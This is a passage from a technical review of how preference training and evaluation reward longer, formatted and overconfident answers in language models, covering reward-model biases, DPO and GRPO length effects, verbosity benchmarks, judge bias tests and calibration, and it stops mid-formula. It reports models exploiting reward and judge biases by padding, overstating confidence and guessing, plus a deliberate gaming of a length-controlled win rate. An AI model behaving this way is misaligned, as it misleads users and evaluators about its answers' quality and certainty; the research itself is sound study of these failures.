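*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets. In about 50,000 choices by Chatbot Arena users, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap was smaller, 198 against 175, in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated specific qualities such as truthfulness instead of giving one general preference.

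These averages do not prove length bias, because stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better. Hu and colleagues (2024), whose analysis Borisov and colleagues summarise, separated the effect of an answer's information content from its other merits and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Developers want to reward useful information, but a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

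*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) investigated this with three datasets: general questions that need long answers (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and artificially generated conversations (RLCD). Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack Exchange and 63.1% in RLCD. The WebGPT data was only mildly biased toward longer answers, but the scores from the reward model trained on it had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and the pairs that were easy to learn were mostly ones in which the preferred answer was longer. This may explain why length had so much influence.

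The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO against these reward models. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they grouped the answers into 20-token length bands and compared answers from before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward.

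They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.64, one of 156 gets 1 and one of 230 gets 0.53. The table shows how often simulated judges preferred each method's answers to those of the imitation model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Dataset | Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | Win rate, PPO with reward model | Win rate, PPO with length formula | Win rate, longest of 8 imitation answers |
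|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula reproduced 6 of the 8 percentage points that ordinary PPO gained on WebGPT and all of the gain on the other two datasets. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The last column suggests that the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens per answer, yet it won more often than the longest of eight imitation answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD but barely changed on Stack Exchange.

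The simulated judges were OpenAI models that may be biased toward longer answers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that a win rate can't establish what a model has learned than for the claim that preference training teaches only length. It also used reward models from 2023, and Fein and colleagues showed that some current ones are biased toward shorter answers.

### DPO can lengthen answers too

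Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. The preferred answers were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summarisation data. After training, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of β, which let the model move further from its starting point, produced longer answers.

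*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO causes part of the verbosity because its calculation is sensitive to length. The paper's modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

Park and colleagues made a different change. They subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward, which adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] + α(|w| − |l|) )

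Here |w| and |l| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers in tokens. Suppose α is 0.01 and training has just begun, so both logarithms are zero. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the new term is 0.5, and the weight on that pair's update falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which length can't explain the preference.

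With this term, average length stayed much closer to that of the imitation model, and GPT-4 win rates at the same β did not change significantly. Some models trained with the length term and a smaller β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with β at 0.5, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation. These models had also moved further from the starting model, so training can change a model considerably without making its answers much longer.

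### A few hundred pairs can create a format bias

Raters also favour formatting such as bold text and lists. *From Lists to Emojis* tested how much biased data a reward model needs to learn this preference. The researchers removed formatted answers from a dataset drawn from UltraFeedback, then added pairs of answers with the same text, in which the preferred answer was formatted and the rejected one was not. They then measured how often the reward model chose the formatted version in 200 new pairs that differed only in format.

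Adding biased pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset, at most about 500 pairs, raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% and the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Adding only 0.14% raised the preference for lists to 71.5%. The added pairs all favoured the same feature, and the two responses in each pair differed only in that feature, which probably made the pattern unusually easy to learn. Ordinary preference data are noisier, so the same share of biased examples might have less effect.

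Assistants trained with the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training, as in PPO or repeated rounds of DPO, than when DPO used a fixed set of answers. The bias spreads from the data to the reward model and then to the assistant in much the same way as a preference for length, although formatting is not in itself padding.

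Deleting every pair with formatted answers was a poor remedy because it discarded 57% of the data and reduced the reward model's accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. Training the reward model to score quality and format separately worked better. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on the difficult comparisons was 72.8%.

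### How GRPO lengthens wrong answers

Answers can also grow when a program does the scoring, as they did while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified one possible cause in GRPO itself. GRPO averages an answer's contribution over its tokens:

weight on each token = advantage of the answer / number of tokens in the answer

GRPO favours shorter answers when they are right and longer ones when they are wrong, because it divides each answer's advantage among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and is 100 tokens long, each token carries a penalty of 0.01. If an equally wrong answer is 1,000 tokens long, the penalty is only 0.001 per token. A short right answer gets more reinforcement per token than a long one, because the same positive advantage is spread over fewer tokens.

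The corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum length. If that constant is 1,000, each token in either wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.001, so making an answer longer no longer reduces the penalty per token. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gave extra weight to questions the model nearly always got right or wrong.

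Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as the reward rose in both cases. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, and the model reasoned about as well. Some of the lengthening in this kind of training is therefore an artefact of the algorithm, although an experiment on a small model can't establish how much of the lengthening in R1-Zero's answers was.

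The formula for PPO does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations do. They suspect that programmers carried this step over from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. A developer who uses PPO to avoid GRPO's bias should therefore check whether the code divides by length.

Other work supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than on right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the value of right and wrong answers as training examples. It found the same performance trends with ordinary GRPO and the corrected version, so the length bias doesn't seem to explain those trends.

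*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores can cause this too, so a developer should also track the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. GRPO's bias should make wrong answers grow faster than right ones, while a reward model that favors length in general should make both longer.

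### Models may write more when they are unsure

Wrong answers can also be longer because the model was unsure. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* tested 14 models on questions whose reference answers had at most three words. The instructions asked for the most concise answer possible, and any response longer than three tokens counted as verbose. GPT-4 gave verbose responses 50.4% of the time. Averaged over the study's five datasets, the rates ranged from 13.6% for Llama 3 70B to 74.2% for Mistral 7B.

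The researchers call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. Some responses repeated the question or were vague, while others listed several possibilities. For instance, when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" instead of "Bunny costumes".

Verbose responses were also less accurate, even though the researchers measured accuracy by the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response, which tends to favour longer responses. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, concise responses scored 27.6 percentage points higher. The models were also more uncertain when they gave verbose responses, on all five datasets. The researchers measured uncertainty in open models from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and in closed models from how much several answers to the same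 question differed.

These results are correlations, and a hard question could make a model both unsure and wordy without one causing the other. Under the three-token limit, a correct full sentence also counts as verbose. Since the study tested finished models, it can't establish whether post-training caused the verbosity.

Length and confidence are nevertheless hard to separate. A vague or rambling answer may be the only sign a user gets that a model is unsure. The researchers used this by passing a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one gave a verbose response. For a system that started with Mistral, this reduced the share of verbose responses on Qasper from 63.8% to 16.2%.

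If a model writes more when it is unsure, a length penalty could remove that sign of uncertainty without improving the model's knowledge. The penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested did raise stated confidence. Padding learned from raters may instead make a model sound more confident, since extra words can give a weak answer an air of authority. Two models with the same average answer length may therefore differ in how sure they sound when they write more. A tester can see this only by recording length, stated confidence and correctness for the same answers.

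### How much length training can remove

Early attempts to control length often reduced quality. Singhal and colleagues tried penalising long answers, leaving them out of training and strengthening the KL penalty. Answers still became longer than the imitation model's, and some runs failed to improve the reward. Changing the preference data worked better in one case. When they balanced the Stack Exchange data so that preferred answers were not longer overall than rejected ones, the trained model averaged 148 tokens, against 203 for the imitation model. Judges preferred the answers of the model trained on balanced data to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

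*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains how adding a length term to the reward can damage quality. In this simplified example, a model writes four answers to one prompt, and the training adds a bonus of 0.10 to the rewards of the two shortest. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality reward | Advantage from quality | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
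|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | +0.06 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| B | 700 | 0.58 | +0.04 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| C | 300 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| D | 300 | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

Training now discourages B, although B's own reward has not changed, and encourages C, which is worse. Such reversals are more common when rewards are graded than when they only separate right from wrong. When Weng and colleagues applied an existing length-control method, GR³, to stored answers, it reversed 11.7% of the advantages with graded rewards and 0.3% with binary ones.

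Their method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone. It then gives a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average answer in that group. In the example, only B would get the bonus. The bonus is larger when the answers with a positive advantage are close in quality.

The researchers trained two models on open-ended tasks such as writing and giving advice. Each score below is an average across three benchmarks, which cover instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing.

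| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward alone | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| Quality reward with GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| Quality reward with QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

QGLAS made responses about 32% shorter than training on quality alone did, and kept 102.0% of the score improvement for Qwen and 98.4% for GLM. GR³ kept 75.5% and 70.2% at similar lengths. QGLAS responses were also about 25% shorter than those of the starting models, so better scores did not require longer responses in this experiment. With two other sources of reward, QGLAS shortened Qwen's responses by 28% to 29% and kept 99.4% of the improvement.

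GLM's score on the instruction-following benchmark fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the quality reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS, so most of the drop came from the quality reward. The drop is not visible in the average because GLM made large gains on the other two benchmarks. On difficult prompts, both models scored a little under one point lower with QGLAS than with the quality reward alone.

The token counts include hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a model could have achieved the whole reduction by reasoning less while padding its answers as much as before. Separate counts would show how much shorter the answers had become.

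## Measuring verbosity with content held fixed

A word count measures how long an answer is, but not how long it needed to be. Suppose two models each answer equal numbers of simple questions, which need 15 words, and complex questions, which need 200. The first model always writes 120 words. The second writes 20 words on simple questions and 220 on complex ones. Both average 120 words, but the first model's answers are 105 words too long on simple questions and 80 too short on complex ones, while the second's are only 5 and 20 words too long.

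A word count also can't distinguish a model's verbosity from a judge's preference for length. Researchers test a model for verbosity by comparing its answers with short ones they know are sufficient. They test a judge for length bias by giving it two answers with the same content but different lengths.

### Comparing a model's answer with a short sufficient one

Borisov and colleagues built YapBench from 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. In 60 of them, the input is meaningless or too vague to act on, such as "42" or "it doesn't work", and a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification is sufficient. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt, and rewrote or removed prompts when they kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. The score for one answer is:

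excess length = max(0, length of the model's answer − length of the sufficient answer)

The benchmark counts characters, because models divide text into tokens differently, and it ignores formatting symbols and hidden reasoning. If a prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius, "0" is sufficient. A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note about pressure has an excess of 146 characters. If the researchers had chosen "0°C" instead, the excess would be 144. The ratio of the two lengths would be much less stable, falling from 147 to 49.

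A model's score on each group of prompts is its median excess, and its overall score is the average of the three medians. The table shows seven of the 76 models tested.

| Model | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
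| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have nearly the same overall score, but they are verbose in different situations. Grok keeps its requests for clarification short but pads its factual answers, while GPT-5 states facts almost as briefly as possible but writes at length when the input is unclear. A developer choosing between them would learn more from the separate scores than from the average.

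GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest excess of all, but this is weak evidence that newer models are generally wordier. Among 57 models, the correlation between release date and overall score was only 0.21, which could easily be chance. Switching on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the verbosity of the visible answer. The overall score rose from 267 to 800 for Qwen-Plus, fell from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek V3.2 and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5.

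YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, so a wrong one-word answer gets a perfect score. It also has no prompts that call for detail, so a model that is curt about everything would do well. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts as a control. The published scores date from the end of 2025, and the project's live leaderboard adds newer models as they appear.

Borisov and colleagues describe ConCISE, a 2025 metric that doesn't need a sufficient answer for comparison. It shortens the model's own answer in three ways, then uses a language model to check that the meaning is preserved. This works on any kind of prompt, but it takes several extra model calls, and the results depend on which model does the shortening. Like other compression tests, it doesn't detect irrelevant facts.

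### Giving a judge the same content at two lengths

Fein and colleagues used concise and verbose versions of the same right answers to test reward models. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, applied a similar method to five language models acting as judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each consisting of a base answer and an expansion that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The bias score is:

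bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer − share in which it prefers the shorter one

If a judge picks the longer answer in 30 of the 50 pairs, picks the shorter one in 8, and calls the other 12 ties, its bias is 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44.

Soumik also took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each to about 40% of its length. In these pairs the longer answer is more complete, so a good judge should prefer it. The table gives the results with a minimal prompt, as well as the bias when the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step.

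| Judge | Bias, minimal prompt | Bias, step-by-step prompt | Complete answer preferred to cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

The last column rules out judges that ignore both length and content, since they would choose the complete answer about half the time. It can't establish that a judge recognises completeness, because one that always picked the longer answer would score 100%. But such a judge would also have a bias near +1 on the expanded pairs, and none came close. Claude's results are the easiest to interpret. It preferred complete answers to cut ones without favouring expansions, so length alone can't explain its choices.

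Soumik reports no margins of error for the bias scores. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin is at most about 0.28, and it is smaller if the judge calls many ties. The biases of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore clearly positive. Claude's preference for shorter answers could be due to chance unless it called most pairs ties, and GPT-4o's score is compatible with a modest bias in either direction. The bias also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o went from near neutral to +0.26 when asked to reason first, so a developer should test a judge with the same prompt that will be used for grading. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer versions of these judges may behave differently.

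In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be an expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored every verdict by which answer was longer, after an earlier analysis by position had inflated the bias. But in those 16 pairs the longer answer was the base answer, so preferring it is not a preference for padding. Checking the length and content of each pair before the test would avoid this problem.

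### What translation adds

Translation suits this kind of test because the source text fixes what the answer should say. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied metrics that score a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. Some are models trained on human ratings of errors, and others are general language models prompted to list errors.

In one experiment, the researchers took professional translations into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors, and joined the first two, three, four and then five segments of each document. A segment is one or two sentences. All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in every language. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so the largest drop equals more than three minor errors.

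The researchers traced the length penalty in one trained metric, MetricX-24, to its training data, which contained few long passages without errors, so the metric had learned to predict errors in long text. When they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors, the penalty shrank in passages of more than three segments.

The other experiment kept the source passage the same and changed only the wording of the translation. A language model rewrote each reference translation five times, and an automatic metric selected two versions of similar quality. Two professional annotators then compared the versions without being told which was meant to be shorter. Both considered the versions equal in 1,759 of the 1,851 pairs, and the other 92 were rejected.

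The trained metrics chose the shorter version between 50.4% and 60.4% of the time, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. Judges based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B chose it close to 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only 40.6% of the time for translations out of English and 42.2% for translations into English. On Soumik's scale, these are biases of +0.19 and +0.16 towards longer text. Soumik's study also found a bias towards longer text in the same model, +0.24, on a different task and with less well-checked pairs.

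The two experiments can give different results for the same judge. Qwen3 8B's scores fell by 5.4 to 13.5 points as passages grew, but the model favored neither shorter nor longer wordings of the same passage. Comparing a judge's scores for short and long texts is therefore a poor way to tell whether it rewards padding.

### Removing length from a win rate

Matched pairs can reveal a judge's bias, but a leaderboard has to rank models whose ordinary answers differ in both length and content. AlpacaEval ranks models using 805 instructions. Each model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer every instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

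Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length can change this figure. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against itself, as expected. An instruction to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and an instruction to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic model to the judge's preferences:

P(model preferred) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ )

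- θ is the model's overall advantage over the baseline.
- Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ is the strength of the association between length and the judge's preference for this model.
- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

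The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer. The value of φ comes from differences between instructions. φ is positive if the judge favours the model more often on instructions where its answers are relatively long, after adjusting for instruction difficulty.

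The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction for answers of equal length. Setting Δ to zero removes the middle term, and the average is taken over all the instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ( θ + ψ · γ )

In a simplified case with one typical instruction, suppose the raw win rate is 60%, which gives log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If φ is 0.66 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes 0.66 × 0.76, or about 0.5. Removing it leaves 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095. The controlled win rate is therefore σ(−0.095), or about 48%, so the model narrowly loses to the baseline.

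The correction made AlpacaEval much less sensitive to instructions about length.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, standard, detailed | Controlled win rate: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |

Claude 2.1 still gained from longer answers after the correction. That could mean the correction was too weak, but an instruction to be concise can also make a model leave out something useful, so even a perfect correction would not necessarily make the three figures equal.

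Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena's users may have their own biases. The closer match is therefore evidence that the corrected score better predicts what people choose, but it can't show that the correction removed only padding.

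The method can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then lost mainly when its answers were short, so a simple regression attributed the losses to length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A mild restriction on φ, which the published version includes, reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%. Anyone using a controlled rate should therefore also check the raw rate and the average length.

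### How leaderboards use these controls

Leaderboards based on human votes can add the same kind of term to the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a version with four style features: answer length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates each model's strength separately from the effect of each style difference, so a model's score is meant to reflect its strength with style held equal. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension to emojis and emotional tone. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time.

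Formatting is worth including. When Soumik gave judges the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, three of the five favoured Markdown by 0.68 to 0.76, well above any judge's bias towards length. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that readability alone does not explain the judges' preference.

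### When length carries content

All of these controls are designed to remove the effect of length. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, meaning that a model influences the judge partly by writing more, and they state that their method assumes the user wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. This is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but if they contain a necessary step or warning, the correction removes credit for part of what made the answer better.

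The regression can't show which is the case, because length is the only information it includes about the answer. In the worked example, suppose that useful content accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 that the regression assigned to length. Only the other 0.2 is bias, so the fair win rate is σ(0.405 − 0.2), or about 55%. The raw rate of 60% is then too high, and the controlled rate of 48% is too low.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu and colleagues, finds that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, which suggests that content often matters. But a longer answer with more information is not always more useful, as the facts about pressure in the freezing-point answer show.

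Training results also suggest that long answers contain both padding and useful material. Weng and colleagues' method, QGLAS, shortened responses with little loss of quality. GRLC, which includes length in the reward, produced responses of similar length but kept only 74.9% of the quality gain for Qwen3-4B and 68.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. A padded answer is then compared with one that may use the same number of words better, while an informative answer is not marked down for being long. But a 300-word reply to a question that needs 30 words would be compared with an equally long reference, so its excess length would not be penalised. The length-controlled win rate has the same limitation, because it removes the reward for writing more without penalising unnecessary length. A separate measure,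 such as YapBench's excess length, is therefore still necessary.

### Regression or rewriting

Regression takes little extra work because it uses answers and verdicts that a leaderboard already has, and it can correct every model's score at once. Its weakness is that the lengths were not assigned experimentally. A model may write more on subjects it knows well, and φ then includes some of the effect of that knowledge. The difficulty term only partly corrects for this, since it measures how hard an instruction is for the baseline.

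Regression is also less reliable when a model's answers rarely match the baseline's length. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer on AlpacaEval, against 2,049 for the baseline. Length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. The 30.2% is a prediction about answers much longer than those GPT-4 usually wrote.

Rewriting changes the length directly, so a consistent preference between two versions with equal content is much stronger evidence that length or wording influenced the judge. This evidence depends on the rewriter keeping the content equal, which people need to check. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an automatic check alone would have let through the 92 pairs that the annotators rejected. Rewriting also replaces some of the model's own words, so it is better for testing a judge than for ranking models.

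A developer can combine the two methods. Suppose they pad a sample of answers to create the length difference in the worked example, and the judge prefers the padded version in 55% of pairs. The log-odds are log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If padding has the same effect on the judge in ordinary comparisons, 0.2 of the 0.5 associated with length is bias, and the corrected win rate is 55%. The remaining 0.3 may come from useful content or from other qualities that longer answers happen to have. To find out which, someone has to read the longer answers and decide whether the added material helps.

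## What overconfidence is and how training produces it

To tell whether a model is overconfident, a tester has to compare its confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Language models give at least three signals of confidence, which can differ.

### Three signals of confidence

One signal is the probability that the model gives its answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probability of each letter as the next token. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the chosen option's probability by the total for all the valid options:

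confidence in A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + …]

If a model gives 36% to "A", 4% to "B" and 60% to other openings such as "The", its confidence in A is 36/40, or 90%. This calculation doesn't work for free text, because a model that is sure of a fact may spread its probability over ten phrasings. For such answers, Xie and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

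The second signal is a number that the model states, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the underlying probabilities. The third is how confident the wording sounds, from "it may have been" to a flat assertion. In ordinary use, this is often the only signal a reader gets.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model assigned none of the dates a high probability, but each reply was just a date, with no sign of doubt.

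### Being wrong, being overconfident and not abstaining

A model that claims 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right is often wrong but not overconfident. A model that claims 99% confidence on each and gets 90 right makes far fewer mistakes, but it is overconfident by 9 percentage points.

Abstaining, or saying "I don't know", is also separate from overconfidence. The first of these models never abstains, yet its confidence is accurate. A third model might decline 50 of 100 questions, answer the rest with 90% confidence and get 35 of them right. Its accuracy on those answers is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 points even though it abstains often.

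A model can also be wrong without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. A model may assign a misconception a high probability and repeat it every time, so asking the question several times would not reveal the mistake.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

In pretraining, the loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that in some context one word follows 70% of the time and another follows 30% of the time. If the model gives the first word probability q and the second 1 − q, its average loss is:

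−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.61 when q is 0.7, 0.76 when q is 0.9 and 1.39 when q is 0.99. It is lowest when the probability matches the frequency and high when the probability is close to 1.

Kalai and colleagues extend this to whole pieces of text. If a model gives its high-probability texts more total probability than their share of the data, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore not have this mismatch. Their argument covers calibration at a single probability threshold, which is a weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence.

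A base model learns how often statements appear in text, which may differ from how often they are true. Calibration also doesn't prevent errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. It plotted the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions against the probability the model assigned to its answers. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

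In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made a similar comparison for six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a text into the user's turns and the assistant's. The table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

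| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Label from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

The researchers measured confidence in all four options for each question, including those the model would not have chosen. In the last three rows, the model rated each option separately, so it could assign 80% to all four when only one was right. That would be a gap of 55 points between its average confidence and the 25% of options that were right, which helps explain why the stated figures are so poor.

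The base models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but their stated confidence was not. So post-training made stated overconfidence worse but wasn't its only source. The comparison can't separate the effects of the post-training stages. That requires experiments on particular rewards and algorithms.

### Reward models favour assured answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards for confidence regardless of whether the answer is right. They compared the rewards for the same answer with a high and a low confidence score attached. All the reward models they tested were biased towards the high score, although the size of the bias varied. A sensible reward would be higher for high confidence only when the answer was right. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalised hedged wording.

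Reinforcement learning can turn such a preference into a habit. Leng and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences consistently overstated their confidence. They developed two versions of PPO, PPO-M and PPO-C, that correct how the reward treats confidence. In tests of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, both versions reduced calibration error while performing about as well as standard PPO. This is good evidence that the reward contributed to the overconfidence, since the rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

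A reward can also raise confidence indirectly, as Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty did.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right. If only right answers earn credit, the first model scores 60% with no errors, while the second scores 70% with 30 errors.

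Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is why models keep guessing after post-training. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give that answer partial credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing invented facts would receive.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the rule in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, answering has a positive expected score when:

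p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

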